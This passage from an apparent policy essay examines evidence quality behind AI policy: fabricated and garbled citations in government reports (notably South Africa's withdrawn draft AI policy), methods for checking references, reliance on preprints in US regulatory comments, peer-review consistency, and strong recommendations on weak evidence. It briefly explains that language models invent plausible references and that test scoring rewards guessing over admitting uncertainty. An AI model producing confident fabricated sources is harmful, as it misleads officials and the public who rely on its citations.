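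But the panel also cites the report for the fact that several AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The original results would be a better source, though the harm is small because the fact is easy to check. If the panel had taken the 77% figure from the same report, it would have copied the error into a United Nations document and made the figure look better supported.

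Double counting happens when a reader treats two reports as separate evidence although they rest on the same data. Claims about how long a task AI can complete rest mostly on METR's measurements, so ten reports that repeat such a claim support it no better than one. Systematic reviewers avoid this by counting each trial once, however many papers describe it. Legislators could do the same by asking how many separate datasets support a claim. The problem is likely to be common, since Murat and colleagues found that more policy documents cite another policy document than cite scholarly work.

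Agreement between the two panels still has some value when the claim is a judgement. If two groups of experts reach the same conclusion from the same data, a misreading is less likely. But the panels share members, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

### What checking costs

The easiest remedy is for writers to record the page or passage that supports each claim. This takes a minute or two if they have the source open. It takes longer if they don't, but they should probably check the source anyway. The UN panel's writers would have struggled to find a passage for their sentence on elections, and the passage for the 75% figure would have mentioned Google. Baethge and Jergas also advise authors to put each reference directly after the claim it supports, rather than at the end of a paragraph, and not to rely on abstracts.

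However, people have been giving this advice for decades and the error rate has stayed the same, so advice alone doesn't seem to work. Someone who did not write the document needs to check it. Suppose two people check each claim, and each check takes 20 minutes. Checking one claim for each of the UN panel's 386 references would take about 257 hours, or more than six working weeks. A random sample of 50 claims would take about 33 hours. If 8% of the claims had major errors, the sample would have a 98% chance of containing at least one. It would be too small to measure the error rate precisely, but large enough for an editor to learn that the document needed more work. Checkers should also look at every factual claim in the executive summary, because that is what most legislators will read and quote.

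AI could speed up checking, since a language model can compare a sentence with a passage in seconds and a person can then review the mismatches. Baethge and Jergas think AI may help find quotation errors but may also spread them, because it is trained on documents that already contain them. Language models also produce references to works that don't exist, so it is risky to use them as the only check.

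Tracing a claim to its original data takes much more work, as Greenberg's use of 766 papers to trace one belief suggests. *Micropublications* proposes that authors share this work by publishing their claims in a form that software can read, with links to the supporting data and methods, so that later readers would not have to reconstruct the whole citation network. This would work only if most authors took part, and they would get little of the benefit from their extra work.

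Correcting errors after publication takes less work but is less effective. *MyCites* proposes a system for marking and reporting inaccurate citations, much as the *New England Journal of Medicine* marked the opioid letter. But *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* argues that once a claim is entrenched, a bias towards citing in its favour counteracts criticism of it. Policymakers can also act on a claim before it is corrected, as they did with the inflated CyberTipline count.

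None of these checks would reliably reveal missing evidence. A checker who compared every citation in the homework example with its source would find that the papers do contain the claim, but would miss the study of 400 pupils. Finding it would take a systematic search, which can occupy a team for months. A government could realistically do that only for the few claims a bill depends on. For the rest, it could ask an expert who disagrees with the document to name the most important study the document leaves out.

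## References that do not exist

A checker who looks up every cited source will sometimes find a fabricated reference, which cites a work that nobody wrote. People could always make these up, but language models produce convincing ones in seconds. In April 2026, South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy because at least six of its 67 references were fabricated.

### Why language models invent references

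A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text. Its training data contains millions of references, which follow a rigid pattern of surname, year, title and journal, so it gets the pattern right almost every time. But the details of a particular paper may appear in that data only once, so the model can produce a correctly formatted reference with wrong facts, often including the name of a real researcher in the field.

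*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues mathematically that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from its initial training should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training should correct these errors but often doesn't, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so training a model to score well on these tests also trains it to guess.

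An experiment by Jake Linardon and colleagues, published in *JMIR Mental Health* in 2025, fits this account. They had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write literature reviews on three disorders. It invented 6% of the references on depression, which has been studied extensively, and 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder, which has been studied far less.

Newer systems often search the web before they answer, and can copy a real record instead of composing one. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed an item in November under the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". That may prove right for people who ask a new model to find sources, but officials also use AI to edit documents, and the model can rewrite the reference list along with the text. In two of the cases below, the institution said its staff had used AI for editing.

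### Three different faults

A reference can be wrong even when the work it cites exists. Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026) describes a reference list that South Africa's Department of Home Affairs attached to a white paper on immigration. The news site News24 could not find some of the listed works. Other entries gave real titles with the wrong authors and dates, and some combined two sources into one.

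| Fault | What a checker finds | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Invented work | No record of it | The claim loses this support |
| Real work, garbled details | A record that partly matches | Usually none, once someone corrects the details |
| Real work that doesn't support the claim | A matching record with the wrong content | The claim loses some or all of this support |

The first two faults can be hard to tell apart. A real title with the wrong author might be a typing mistake, or a model might have assembled the reference from pieces. Garbled references are also very common. In Linardon and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o invented 20% of its 176 references, and 45% of the real ones contained errors.

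The third fault, the quotation error, probably does more damage overall because it is hard to spot and was already common before people wrote with AI.

### South Africa's draft policy

Cabinet approved the draft on 25 March 2026. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published it on 10 April and gave the public until 10 June to comment (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026).

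The organisation Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, on 24 April to raise problems with the draft. News24 published its findings the next day. Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings* reports that the 86-page document had 67 references, at least six of which News24 identified as fictitious. Some of these cited articles in real journals, including *AI & Society* and the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, whose editors confirmed that they had never published them.

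African Insider reports that the department at first maintained that the discrepancies did not affect the policy's substance. But Malatsi withdrew the whole draft on 26 April. He said the "most plausible explanation" was that staff had included AI-generated citations without verifying them, and promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* describes a parliamentary hearing on 26 May that gave a fuller account. By then the department had suspended two officials, who acknowledged that the drafters had used ChatGPT to edit the document, which nobody had disclosed earlier. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, said the references came from a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish. When the committee's chair asked whether the false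 references had really come from Chile, she would not confirm it because the investigation was still under way.

The Chilean explanation is incomplete even if it is true. Translation can garble the title of a real article, but it can't easily produce references to articles that the named journals' editors have no trace of. Either the Chilean document already contained invented references, or they were added later.

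According to ITWeb, Malatsi told the committee that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference" and that the department had no system for catching undisclosed AI use. He gave a similar account in September, from which Whitehead (2026) took the headline *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. Yet the ministry had apparently read the document with some care. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that Malatsi described the ministry's feedback as "very, very robust" from the first draft. Both statements can be true, because people who review a policy tend to read the proposals and skip the bibliography.

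The department then appointed seven unpaid outside experts to challenge the policy's positions and check its evidence and references. Department staff still do the drafting. Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, and a notice dated 12 June made it official.

In May the department planned to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027, but the timetable has since slipped. By late October the plan was to send the draft to Cabinet by March 2027 and invite public comment only after that, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reports that in late November the officials rewriting the draft told MPs they had no mandate to brief them. The consultation, which should have closed in June 2026, may therefore not reopen until after March 2027.

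Some accounts of the affair also contain errors. ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) calls several of the cited journals fictitious, although only the articles are. It also changes News24's "at least six" false references to "as many as six", turning a minimum into a maximum. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that at least 10% of the references to academic sources were fictitious. Six of 67 is 9%, though the law firm may have left non-academic sources out of its total.

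Home Affairs handled its own false references differently. It said that nothing in the white paper's text cited the reference list, which somebody seemed to have generated and attached afterwards, so it withdrew only the list. It maintains that the policy is unaffected, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1548*. It also suspended two senior officials and hired two law firms to manage the disciplinary process and review every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022. It gave that date as the release of the first large language model, but large language models existed before then, and the date is when ChatGPT was released.

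### Other governments, and the firms they hire

The White House's child-health report of May 2025 is the best-known American case. A commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cited at least seven studies that did not exist. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found the false citations, and an epidemiologist named as an author of one study said she had not written it. The Washington Post then found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's software leaves. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and posted a corrected version, and the health department said the report's substance was the same.

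Deloitte, a consulting firm, published reports with nonexistent references twice in a year. In Australia, it charged the government about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. Deloitte had also attributed invented words to a judge. It repaid the final instalment of its fee and issued a corrected report, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o but kept the same recommendations.

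The second case was in Canada, where Newfoundland and Labrador had paid Deloitte for a plan to deal with its shortage of nurses and doctors. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how Deloitte cited fake studies under the names of real researchers. The Independent, a local news site, found the fake citations. Deloitte said it would correct them but stood by its recommendations.

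Researchers at a German university checked a report on cyber threats by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and counted 26 faulty footnotes out of 492, or about 5%. Many contained web links that led nowhere, which clicking on them would have revealed. ENISA acknowledged the errors and said it had used AI for minor editing. It announced no change to its findings.

In each of these cases an outsider found the fault after publication. The same happened to KPMG, another consulting firm, which withdrew a report on AI agents in June after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said its claims about their use of AI were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). Those organisations could see at once that the claims were wrong, but most documents have no readers who can do that. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five government cases, and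 nobody knows how many others have gone unnoticed.

Two later cases are more serious because a decision seems to have depended on the invented source. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), a US federal judge found that the health department had built its teenage pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist. Crosscheck adds that the false citations appeared "exactly where the law demanded evidence and none was available".

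Bizcommunity's *Labour Court slams CCMA commissioner for relying on AI hallucination* reports that a South African labour commissioner relied on a judgment that did not exist. The commissioner's decision allowed former Post Office employees to pursue unfair dismissal claims while the organisation was in business rescue, a form of protection from creditors.

### From research papers into policy

Researchers make the same mistake. Nature has reported an analysis of computer-science conference papers in which over 2.5% of those from 2025 contained at least one potentially invented citation, compared with 0.3% of those from 2024. Computer scientists probably use language models more than most researchers, so the rate for science as a whole may be lower. The citations are only "potentially" invented because software of this kind flags a reference when it can't match it to a known work, and some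 unmatched references are just garbled or obscure.

A later count gave a lower figure. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-generated text, said it had found more than 100 invented citations in over 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. That is about 1.1% of the accepted papers, all of which had passed peer review. The two estimates cover different conferences and use different methods, so they don't show that the problem is shrinking.

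Both figures count papers with at least one invented citation, so the share of individual references must be far lower. Policy writers still have reason to worry, because invented references can spread through real papers. Suppose a reviewed article contains one. An official who trusts the journal copies the reference into a briefing without checking it, and a second official copies it from the briefing into another document. Someone who searches for the title will find it in an article and two government documents, which looks like confirmation. Google Scholar makes this worse by creating entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented article can get its own entry.

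Greenberg described this amplification in research on muscle disease, though the chains of citations he traced ended in a few real experiments. A checker can avoid being fooled by confirming that the work itself is on the publisher's site or in a library, and not relying on other people's mentions of it.

### How to check a reference

Most academic articles have a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the publisher's page. Looking it up is the fastest first step, but it isn't enough. In Linardon and colleagues' experiment, nearly two-thirds of the DOIs on invented references led to real articles on unrelated subjects, so a checker who only confirmed that the page loaded would have accepted those references.

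| Step | What the checker does | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the identifier | Follows the DOI to the publisher's page | An invented reference with another article's DOI |
| Match the title and authors | Compares them, and the date, with the publisher's record | A real work that doesn't support the claim |
| Open the source | Gets the full text instead of relying on a search result | The same |
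| Compare it with the claim | Finds the passage and reads around it | Mistakes in the source itself |

Laws, court judgments and many government reports have no DOI, so the checker has to start at the second step. If a search finds nothing, the work may still exist, especially if it is old or in another language. The checker can look through the cited journal issue or ask the editor, as News24 did. Asking the drafter for a copy is quicker, since anyone who has read a source should be able to produce it.

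Checking only a sample of references is risky when few are false. Suppose that exactly six of the 67 references in the South African draft were false, and that an official had checked 10 at random. The first would have a 61 in 67 chance of being sound. If it was, the second would have a 60 in 66 chance, and so on down to 52 in 58 for the tenth. Multiplying these gives about a 36% chance that the official would have missed all six.

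| References checked | Chance of missing all six | Chance of missing it if only one is false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 85% |
| 20 | 11% | 70% |
| 30 | 2% | 55% |
| 67 | 0% | 0% |

The official would have needed to check 26 references to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six that do not exist. Following the first two steps for all 67 would have taken about two and a quarter hours, at two minutes each, which is very little for a document that goes to Cabinet. It seems best to check that every reference exists, and to use random sampling only for the slow step of comparing sources with claims.

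Software can do the first two steps faster. GPTZero says that its checker catches 99 of every 100 flawed citations but raises more false alarms as a result. GPTZero sells the checker and produced that figure itself, so a buyer should want an independent test on policy documents, which cite many reports and web pages that are missing from academic databases.

False alarms matter more as fabrications become rarer. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5% of sound references. In the South African draft, it would flag the six false references and about three sound ones, so most of its warnings would be right. In a report with 500 references, only one of them false, it would flag that one and about 25 sound ones. Someone therefore has to look for each flagged work before accusing anybody of inventing it.

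South Africa's department also wants staff to disclose their use of AI. That would help honest drafters know what is expected of them, but Malatsi told MPs that some people won't disclose it, on purpose or by accident. Checking the references works whether or not staff disclose their use of AI, and it also catches mistakes people made without AI.

### Whether one false reference sinks a document

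Malatsi said the false references had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the entire draft, and there is a good argument for this. About the easiest thing to check in a policy document is whether its references exist. If nobody checked that, readers have little reason to think anyone checked harder things, such as whether the studies were sound or the proposals would work. A public consultation also takes up thousands of people's time, and they are entitled to a document that its authors have read properly.

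The opposite view is that a false reference shows that the process was poor, not that the claim is false. In *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, the law firm Fasken expects the direction of South Africa's policy to stay much the same, because the department based the draft on a 2024 framework that is still in place. NeurIPS similarly said that incorrect references in its papers did not necessarily invalidate the papers' content.

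DLA Piper's criticisms of the draft support this view. The firm notes that the department proposed an "AI insurance superfund" without saying who would pay for it, and a code of conduct for AI professionals without saying who they are. Correct references would not have fixed either problem. The draft also proposed appointing an AI ombudsperson, and the six invented articles in its bibliography do not make that a bad idea.

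The second view is logically right, but it is too convenient for the institution that made the mistake. Both times Deloitte corrected its references, it kept its recommendations, and the White House also kept its conclusions. Other evidence may have been sufficient, or the authors may have reached their conclusions first and added references for appearance, which would be a worse problem than the false references. Readers can't tell which unless the authors list each claim that lost a source and say what supports it now.

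How much a false reference matters depends on what it supported. At Home Affairs, the false references supported nothing because nobody had cited the list, but attaching it still made the white paper look better researched than it was. At the other extreme, the labour commissioner treated an invented judgment as legal authority for the decision.

A grader can test any document by crossing out the invented references and rating each claim on the evidence that remains. If a claim rested only on an invented study, it has no evidence, and the authors should withdraw it until they find some. The grader should also check all the other references, because the process that let one invented reference through probably let through more.

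Nonexistent references can also do political damage. Kyrylenko (2026), in *RFK Jr.’s “Gold-standard Science” Runs Into Another AI Citation Scandal*, treats a citation scandal under Kennedy as a reason why Washington should not hold such power at all. Bad footnotes don't justify that conclusion, but an agency that publishes them makes it easy to argue.

South Africa's withdrawal was defensible, despite its drawbacks. The department could instead have listed the claims that cited nonexistent sources, corrected the bibliography and extended the consultation by a few weeks. But it would then have had to vouch for the other 61 references, and in April it had not checked them.

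## How much weight an unreviewed preprint can bear

A reference that exists and supports the claim may still be a preprint, which perhaps nobody outside the research team has examined. The trial of novices in the biology laboratory first appeared as a preprint, as does much research on AI.

One policy is to rely only on reviewed work, because a preprint can contain mistakes that a referee would have caught, and a company can post an advertisement in the form of a paper. Readers also have fewer clues to quality than they used to. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed three large preprint repositories and found that language models let researchers produce more manuscripts, and that complex language is becoming an unreliable sign of good science.

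The main argument for using preprints is that journal review is slow. Suppose a journal took nine months to review a measurement of how long a task AI can complete. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI could complete tasks more than five times as long by the time the measurement was published. Officials who refused to read preprints would probably use company announcements and news stories instead of waiting for the journal, and those aren't peer reviewed either.

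### What people send to American regulators

US agencies must generally invite and consider public comments when they propose a rule. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined the evidence in such comments. They searched the Federal Register for AI terms and kept 40 dockets (the files for proposed rules or requests for information) from 10 agencies. Each docket had to be clearly about AI and to have led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

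The dockets received 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues dropped near-identical letters from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, about 80% of which came from individuals. That left 2,664, so the results describe long comments, not the public's response as a whole.

A language model extracted the citations, finding about 81% of the footnotes and references in a test on comments the researchers had labelled by hand. Fixed rules then sorted most of the sources, for example by treating a .gov address as a government resource and a match in a scholarly database as a research article. For 2,714 citations that the rules could not place, another model searched the web. The researchers kept only its high-confidence answers, and of the 623 of these checked by hand, 620 were correct.

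| Type of source | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Websites, including news and company pages | 14,403 | 54% |
| Research articles | 5,364 | 20% |
| Government resources | 5,095 | 19% |
| Legal sources | 1,678 | 6% |

A preprint that a journal published later still counts as a preprint here, because each article's status was recorded on the day of the comment. Of 4,451 research citations, 1,867 (41.9%) were to preprints. The smaller total leaves about 900 research citations unaccounted for. Of 921 distinct preprints, 401 (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Some of the other 520 were too recent to have got through review, so not all of them are failures.

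Commenters cited websites nearly eight times as often as preprints, so an agency that banned preprints but accepted web pages would exclude only the less common of the two sources.

In the study, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of equal length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. The share of preprints did not differ reliably between these groups. Preprints made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38.5% for universities, but the business figure is based on only 117 citations. Self-citation was common in all groups, but 38 commenters, or 5% of the total, made 55% of all self-citations.

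Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone show little sign of businesses overwhelming regulators with technical information. That seems right, though as they note, companies also have lobbyists, media access and invitations to testify. They go too far in calling civil society groups "honest brokers" who widen a regulator's choices. A campaign group can cite fifty papers that all support the same position, and the study did not record which policy a comment favoured or how it used its sources.

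Their own paper is an unreviewed manuscript, and it has slips that a referee might have caught. They describe 40 dockets, but they list 26 for one of their statistical models. They write that businesses "most often refer to their own research", although their table shows universities doing so far more often. They also compare their 41.9% with a 2025 study of the United States, Europe and South Korea, which they say tracked preprints in "AI policy documents". That study covered academic publications containing the keywords "AI" and "policy", and measured the share that cited at least one preprint from arXiv, the main repository for AI research. The share rose from under 5% in all three regions in 2015 to between 38% and 42% in 2024, although the American figure had been 50% the year before. A publication counts towards that share even if only one of its sixty references is a preprint, so the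 similarity to 41.9% is a coincidence. None of these slips undermines the main count, which was about 94% accurate in a hand check of 180 papers.

### What peer review adds

Most comparisons of preprints with their published versions come from biomedicine, many of them from the COVID-19 years. Liam Brierley and colleagues (*PLOS Biology*, 2022) examined preprints that journals had published by the end of April 2020. The abstract's conclusions had changed in 17.2% of the COVID-19 papers and 7.2% of the others, though most changes did not alter the message. Clarissa Carneiro and colleagues found in 2020 that published articles reported their methods more completely than preprints, by only about five percentage points.

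These results are reassuring about preprints that get published, but they don't cover those that journals rejected or that nobody submitted. More than half of the preprints in the comments to American regulators had not been published. A paper may also change little in review either because it was sound from the start or because the referees missed its faults.

Peer reviewers can miss a great deal. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a peer-reviewed study of the drug hydroxychloroquine, based on hospital records from the company Surgisphere. Within days, the World Health Organization paused part of a large trial. Three of the study's authors retracted it in June, after Surgisphere refused to give independent reviewers the full data.

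NeurIPS, an AI conference, has twice tested how consistent its peer review is. In 2014 its organisers sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them (26%). Committees that each accepted 22.5% of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%, so review was more consistent than chance, but not by a wide margin. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%. In both years, about half of the accepted papers would have been different if review had been repeated.

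Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, later counted the papers' citations. Reviewers' scores were unrelated to citations among accepted papers but somewhat related among rejected ones. They concluded that the review process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

NeurIPS committees can reasonably disagree about a sound paper, because they also judge whether the work is new and interesting. But an official shouldn't read much into the difference between a paper that got in and one that narrowly didn't. Peer review seems to justify a modest increase in confidence, though it is a poor basis for a rule that admits one paper as evidence and excludes the other.

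### Two papers from MIT

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) reports that an unnamed American company gave an AI tool to more than a thousand materials scientists. Those with early access supposedly discovered 44% more new materials, with the best scientists gaining the most. Toner-Rodgers was a doctoral student in economics at MIT, and two of the university's leading economists praised the work.

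Two official texts used the preprint in spring 2025. On 27 March, the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025) presented the preprint's 44% figure to Congress as a finding, without mentioning that the paper was unreviewed. Five days later, in *The transformative power of AI*, European Central Bank president Lagarde (2025) cited the preprint as evidence that high performers benefit disproportionately from AI. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists both texts in its entry on the case.

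A computer scientist with experience in materials science had already raised questions about the paper in January, according to the newsletter *Radiologists use AI to automate tasks, not jobs*. The two economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, took concerns to MIT, which began a confidential review in early February. On 16 May 2025, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It did not publish the review's findings, citing student privacy law. It asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn because the author had not done so as directed, and arXiv's administrators withdrew it on 20 May.

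So both officials' texts relied on the paper at least about seven weeks after MIT began investigating it, and outsiders had no way of knowing about the investigation. The author had submitted the paper to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, and waiting for the journal's decision might have helped, but referees rarely check that a company's data exist. The person who saw the problem knew how materials research works, and an economics journal might not have asked anyone with that knowledge to review the paper.

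The Congressional Research Service corrected its brief well. It dated the new version 16 May, removed its summary of the materials study and added a note quoting MIT's warning. The original brief said that the conflict between the materials study and two other studies over which workers gain most showed "how much is still unknown". The new version keeps that phrase, even though the two remaining studies agree.

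Lagarde's speech still had no correction in July 2026. Its argument still has some support without the paper, because the speech also cites studies of running a business and of investing. But it cites both as working papers too, so a reader should be less confident in the conclusion than the speech suggests.

The other case is a working paper on cybercrime, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, from April 2025, by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and Safe Security, a company that sells security products. They analysed about 2,800 ransomware incidents and attributed roughly 80% of those in 2024 to groups that use AI. In the subtitle, they described 80% of attacks as "AI-driven". This is a different claim, because a gang that only uses a chatbot to polish its ransom notes also counts as using AI.

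That autumn, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper said, without evidence, that almost every major ransomware group used AI. It even counted Emotet among them, an old malware family that was no longer active. MIT took the paper down and said on its website that an update was under way. The figure had spread in the press, but it is unclear whether any government relied on it.

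A specialist could probably have spotted the problems with the ransomware paper in an afternoon. The problems with the materials paper would have been harder to catch, because a reader would have needed either access to the data or someone at the company who could confirm that the experiment took place.

### Rules that governments already have

Several official rules cover unreviewed evidence, but most of them apply to the document a government publishes and not to each source behind it.

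| Rule | What it covers | How it treats unreviewed sources |
|---|---|---|
| US peer review bulletin, 2004 | Influential scientific information that federal agencies publish | Agencies may use them, but must get their own document reviewed |
| US order on "gold standard science", 2025 | Science that federal agencies conduct, use or publish | It makes unbiased peer review one of nine standards |
| IPCC procedures | The IPCC's climate reports | Authors may use them after assessing their quality |
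| UK Aqua Book | Analysis for government decisions | It asks for checks in proportion to the stakes |
| EU Regulatory Scrutiny Board | The European Commission's impact assessments | The board reviews the assessment as a whole |

The American bulletin, from the Office of Management and Budget, has stricter requirements for assessments that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year, or that are novel or controversial, as most federal assessments of AI risk would be. It sensibly allows that publication in a journal may be adequate review, but doesn't assume it always is, since journals vary. It exempts urgent health and safety information. It would not have stopped the 44% from reaching Congress, because it binds executive agencies and the Congressional Research Service works for the legislature.

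President Trump signed the order on "gold standard science" on 23 May 2025, a day after the White House published its child-health report, which cited nonexistent studies. The order requires science to be reproducible, transparent and free of conflicts of interest, among other things. Few scientists would disagree with these requirements, but thousands signed an open letter against the order, mainly because it lets political appointees decide whether research has broken the rules and correct it. A strict reading of "reproducible" would also be awkward for AI, because nobody can repeat a test of a model after the company retires it, however careful the test was.

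IPCC authors must give priority to peer-reviewed literature. They may use other sources, such as government or industry reports, if they assess the quality and keep a copy for reviewers. They may not use blogs, social media or broadcasts. For the 2021 report on physical science, they could discuss a submitted paper in early drafts, but had to drop it unless a journal had accepted it by 31 January 2021. This deadline rule would be hard to copy exactly in AI, where many important papers never go to a journal.

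Someone also needs to enforce such a rule. In 2007 the IPCC wrote that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date it took from a report by the campaign group WWF. In 2010 it admitted the error and acknowledged that its authors had not properly applied its existing standards. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* recounts that the InterAcademy Council independently reviewed the IPCC's whole process in the same year.

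The most useful European precedent is in food law. Since 2021, companies that want approval for a food product have had to notify the European Food Safety Authority of their safety studies before starting them, so they can't quietly drop a study that goes badly. If AI developers had to do the same for safety tests, graders could count the tests that went unreported.

### Weighing a preprint

The following checks would help an official decide how far to trust a particular preprint, which none of these rules covers. Most of the checks take less than an hour.

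| Check | What the official does | If the answer is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Saves a dated copy and looks for a later or published version | Cite nothing until this is done |
| Open data and code | Finds out whether an outsider could rerun the analysis, or has at least seen the data | Use the paper only as a lead |
| Preregistration | Compares the results with a plan dated before the data came in | Treat the finding as exploratory |
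| Independence | Looks up who employs and funds the authors | Look for a source with no stake in the answer |
| Replication | Searches for the same result in separate data | Write "one study found" |
| Rapid review | Pays two specialists for a written opinion within two weeks | Do not rest a rule on the paper |
| Recheck date | Sets a date for repeating the search | Treat the claim as expired |

It seems better to let these checks decide what the official may use the preprint for. Adding them up as points would be a mistake, because a neat preregistration could then make up for data that nobody has seen. Any preprint can justify asking a company a question or requesting research. To support a factual claim in a policy document, a preprint should have been replicated or have data that someone outside the team has examined, and the document should call it a preprint. If a rule depends on the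 claim, the preprint should also have passed a rapid review.

At least one rapid reviewer should know the setting, not just the statistics. MIT Press set a precedent for quick review in 2020, when it launched the journal *Rapid Reviews: COVID-19* to commission fast public reviews of important preprints. A government could commission such reviews for the handful of papers behind a bill, though not for every reference.

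By these standards, the materials paper could only have counted as a lead, because it described one anonymous company and no separate data backed it up. The ransomware paper would have failed on independence, and then almost certainly at the rapid review.

The checks are separate from a GRADE rating, which is already lowered for bias and the other flaws a referee would look for. Lowering it another level just because a paper is unreviewed would count the same flaw twice.

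### A preprint that Congress still has

The revised brief from the Congressional Research Service still relies on *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, by Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues, and links to a copy on SSRN, a preprint site. The companies in the study gave some software developers early access to GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. Microsoft ran its experiment in 2022, and Accenture and an anonymous electronics manufacturer ran theirs in 2023.

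Cui and colleagues pooled data on 4,867 developers and estimated that those who used the tool completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which implies a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed version | Poor: the authors can replace the file behind the link, and the brief does not give a version |
| Open data and code | Mixed: the companies hold the records, but two of the three are named |
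| Preregistration | Unclear: the companies ran the experiments in the ordinary course of business |
| Independence | Poor: some of the authors worked for Microsoft, which owns GitHub |
| Replication | Fair: there were three experiments, though each was imprecise alone |
| Rapid review | Needed only if a bill depends on the claim |
| Recheck date | Overdue: the tool dates from 2022 and 2023 |

Microsoft's involvement counts both for and against the paper. The company profits if people believe that Copilot works, so its employees' choice of outcomes deserves scepticism. But their involvement also makes it very unlikely that the experiment never happened, which was the main possibility nobody could rule out for the doctoral student's materials paper. An official who considered only independence would have ranked the materials paper higher.

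The study is good enough to support a claim about an early tool at the time it was tested. It is weak support for a claim about programmers today, because current AI agents write whole programs rather than suggesting the next few lines. AI tools may also speed up some programmers and slow down others. In 2025 METR found that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools on software projects they knew well. That is compatible with the Copilot result, in which newer employees gained more, but it shows that a single average can hide large differences between programmers.

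The brief omits the size of the effect and the fact that Microsoft employees helped write the study. A better version would say that developers who used an early coding assistant in trials in 2022 and 2023 completed an estimated 26% more tasks, with a plausible range of 6% to 46%, and that some of the researchers worked for the company that sells the assistant. Before printing that version, the analyst should check whether a journal has published the paper and whether the estimate changed.

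## When weak evidence justifies a rule

Even after checking every source, a legislator will often be left with a claim rated low or very low, like most of the AI claims graded so far. Clinical guideline panels have the same problem, and GRADE lets them make strong recommendations on weak evidence in a few situations.

### Strong advice on weak evidence

*GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013) discourages strong recommendations when certainty is low or very low, but accepts five exceptions. In all five, a panel would feel little regret if later evidence showed that its advice was wrong. The last column of the table gives a possible AI policy example of each.

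| Situation | Medical example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible benefit when a life is at risk | Give vitamin K to a patient on warfarin who is bleeding in the brain | Have chatbots direct suicidal users to a crisis line |
| Uncertain benefit, certain harm or high cost | Don't scan healthy people from head to toe for cancer | Don't collect every adult's identity documents for an unproven protection |
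| Two options that may work equally well, one clearly less harmful | Treat an early stomach lymphoma with antibiotics before radiation or surgery | Estimate users' ages without storing their documents |
| Two options that do work equally well, one possibly more harmful | Avoid certain blood pressure drugs in pregnancy | Avoid training data that may contain abuse images if clean data work as well |
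| Modest benefit, possible catastrophe | Don't give testosterone to men with prostate cancer | Don't release a model that might help someone make a pandemic virus |

The fifth exception seems to fit severe AI risks, but how it applies depends on what counts as the treatment. If the treatment is releasing a model, the possible catastrophe supports strong advice against release. If the treatment is a ban on release, its benefit is uncertain and its harm is certain, so the second exception supports strong advice against the ban. In medicine, the default is usually not to treat the patient, but people disagree about the default for AI. A panel should therefore compare release and restriction directly, without assuming that either is the default.

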